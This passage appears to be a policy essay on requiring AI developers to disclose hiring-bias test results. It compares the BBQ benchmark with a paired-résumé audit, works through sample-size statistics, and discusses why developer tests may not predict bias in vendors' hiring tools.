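A disclosure requirement is the easiest design to add to an existing frontier law, and bias in hiring is one of the easier harms to measure. A developer could comply most quickly by publishing its score on BBQ, a set of about 58,000 multiple-choice questions that a team led from New York University released in 2021. OpenAI and Anthropic have published BBQ results for some of their models.

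A typical BBQ question describes two people, such as an older and a younger man, and asks which of them is bad with computers. In one version, the text doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". Another version includes the information needed to answer. The benchmark measures how often a model relies on a stereotype when the information is missing, and whether it still does so when the text contradicts the stereotype.

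A résumé test would be more useful to an employer. Suppose a developer takes 2,500 résumés and makes two versions of each, one with a name associated with white applicants and one with a name associated with Black applicants. It asks the model whether to interview each person. In 100 pairs only the white-associated version gets an interview, in 50 pairs only the Black-associated version does, and in the other 2,350 the answers match. The gap is

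(100 − 50) / 2,500 = 2 percentage points.

The standard error is roughly √(100 + 50) / 2,500, or half a percentage point, so the margin of error is about one point either way. The model probably favours the white-associated names. With 250 pairs and the same proportions, the margin would be about three points, and the developer could truthfully report that it had found no statistically significant bias. A disclosure rule therefore has to cover the size of the test as well as its result.

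A good disclosure would contain at least:

- the exact version of the model, and who ran the test;
- the instructions, occupations and names, with some résumés held back so that the developer can't train the model on them;
- interview rates for each group and for combinations such as older women, with margins of error;
- results under several realistic sets of instructions;
- any correction the developer tried, and how well it worked;
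- important uses that it hasn't tested.

If each developer chose its own résumés and instructions, nobody could compare their results. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms. A common résumé test that outsiders could repeat would be a modest first step towards that system.

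### Why the score may not predict bias in a hiring tool

Even a well-run test measures the model as the developer supplies it, but applicants encounter a vendor's finished product. BBQ is a particularly weak guide because a model can get full marks on its ambiguous questions by declining to guess, which a hiring tool that has to rank 400 applicants can't do.

The vendor may also retrain the model, remove names from résumés before the model processes them, or use it only to measure how closely a résumé matches the job description. Any of these changes could reduce the bias or introduce a new one. Removing names, for instance, leaves graduation dates on the résumé, which reveal an applicant's age.

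The instructions matter too. Karvonen and Marks found that realistic hiring tasks brought out bias that simple prompts hadn't, so a developer that published only the results from simple prompts would have reported a nearly fair model. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues more generally that risk depends on context, although much of the debate treats it as an objective property of the model.

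The developer's test could still help vendors trace the source of a gap if they could run the same résumés through their own products and compare the results. A gap that appeared in both tests would probably come from the model, while one that appeared only in the product's test would suggest that the vendor's changes or instructions caused it. H.R. 8094 would require vendors to link to the developer's disclosure, but it wouldn't expressly require them to repeat the developer's tests.
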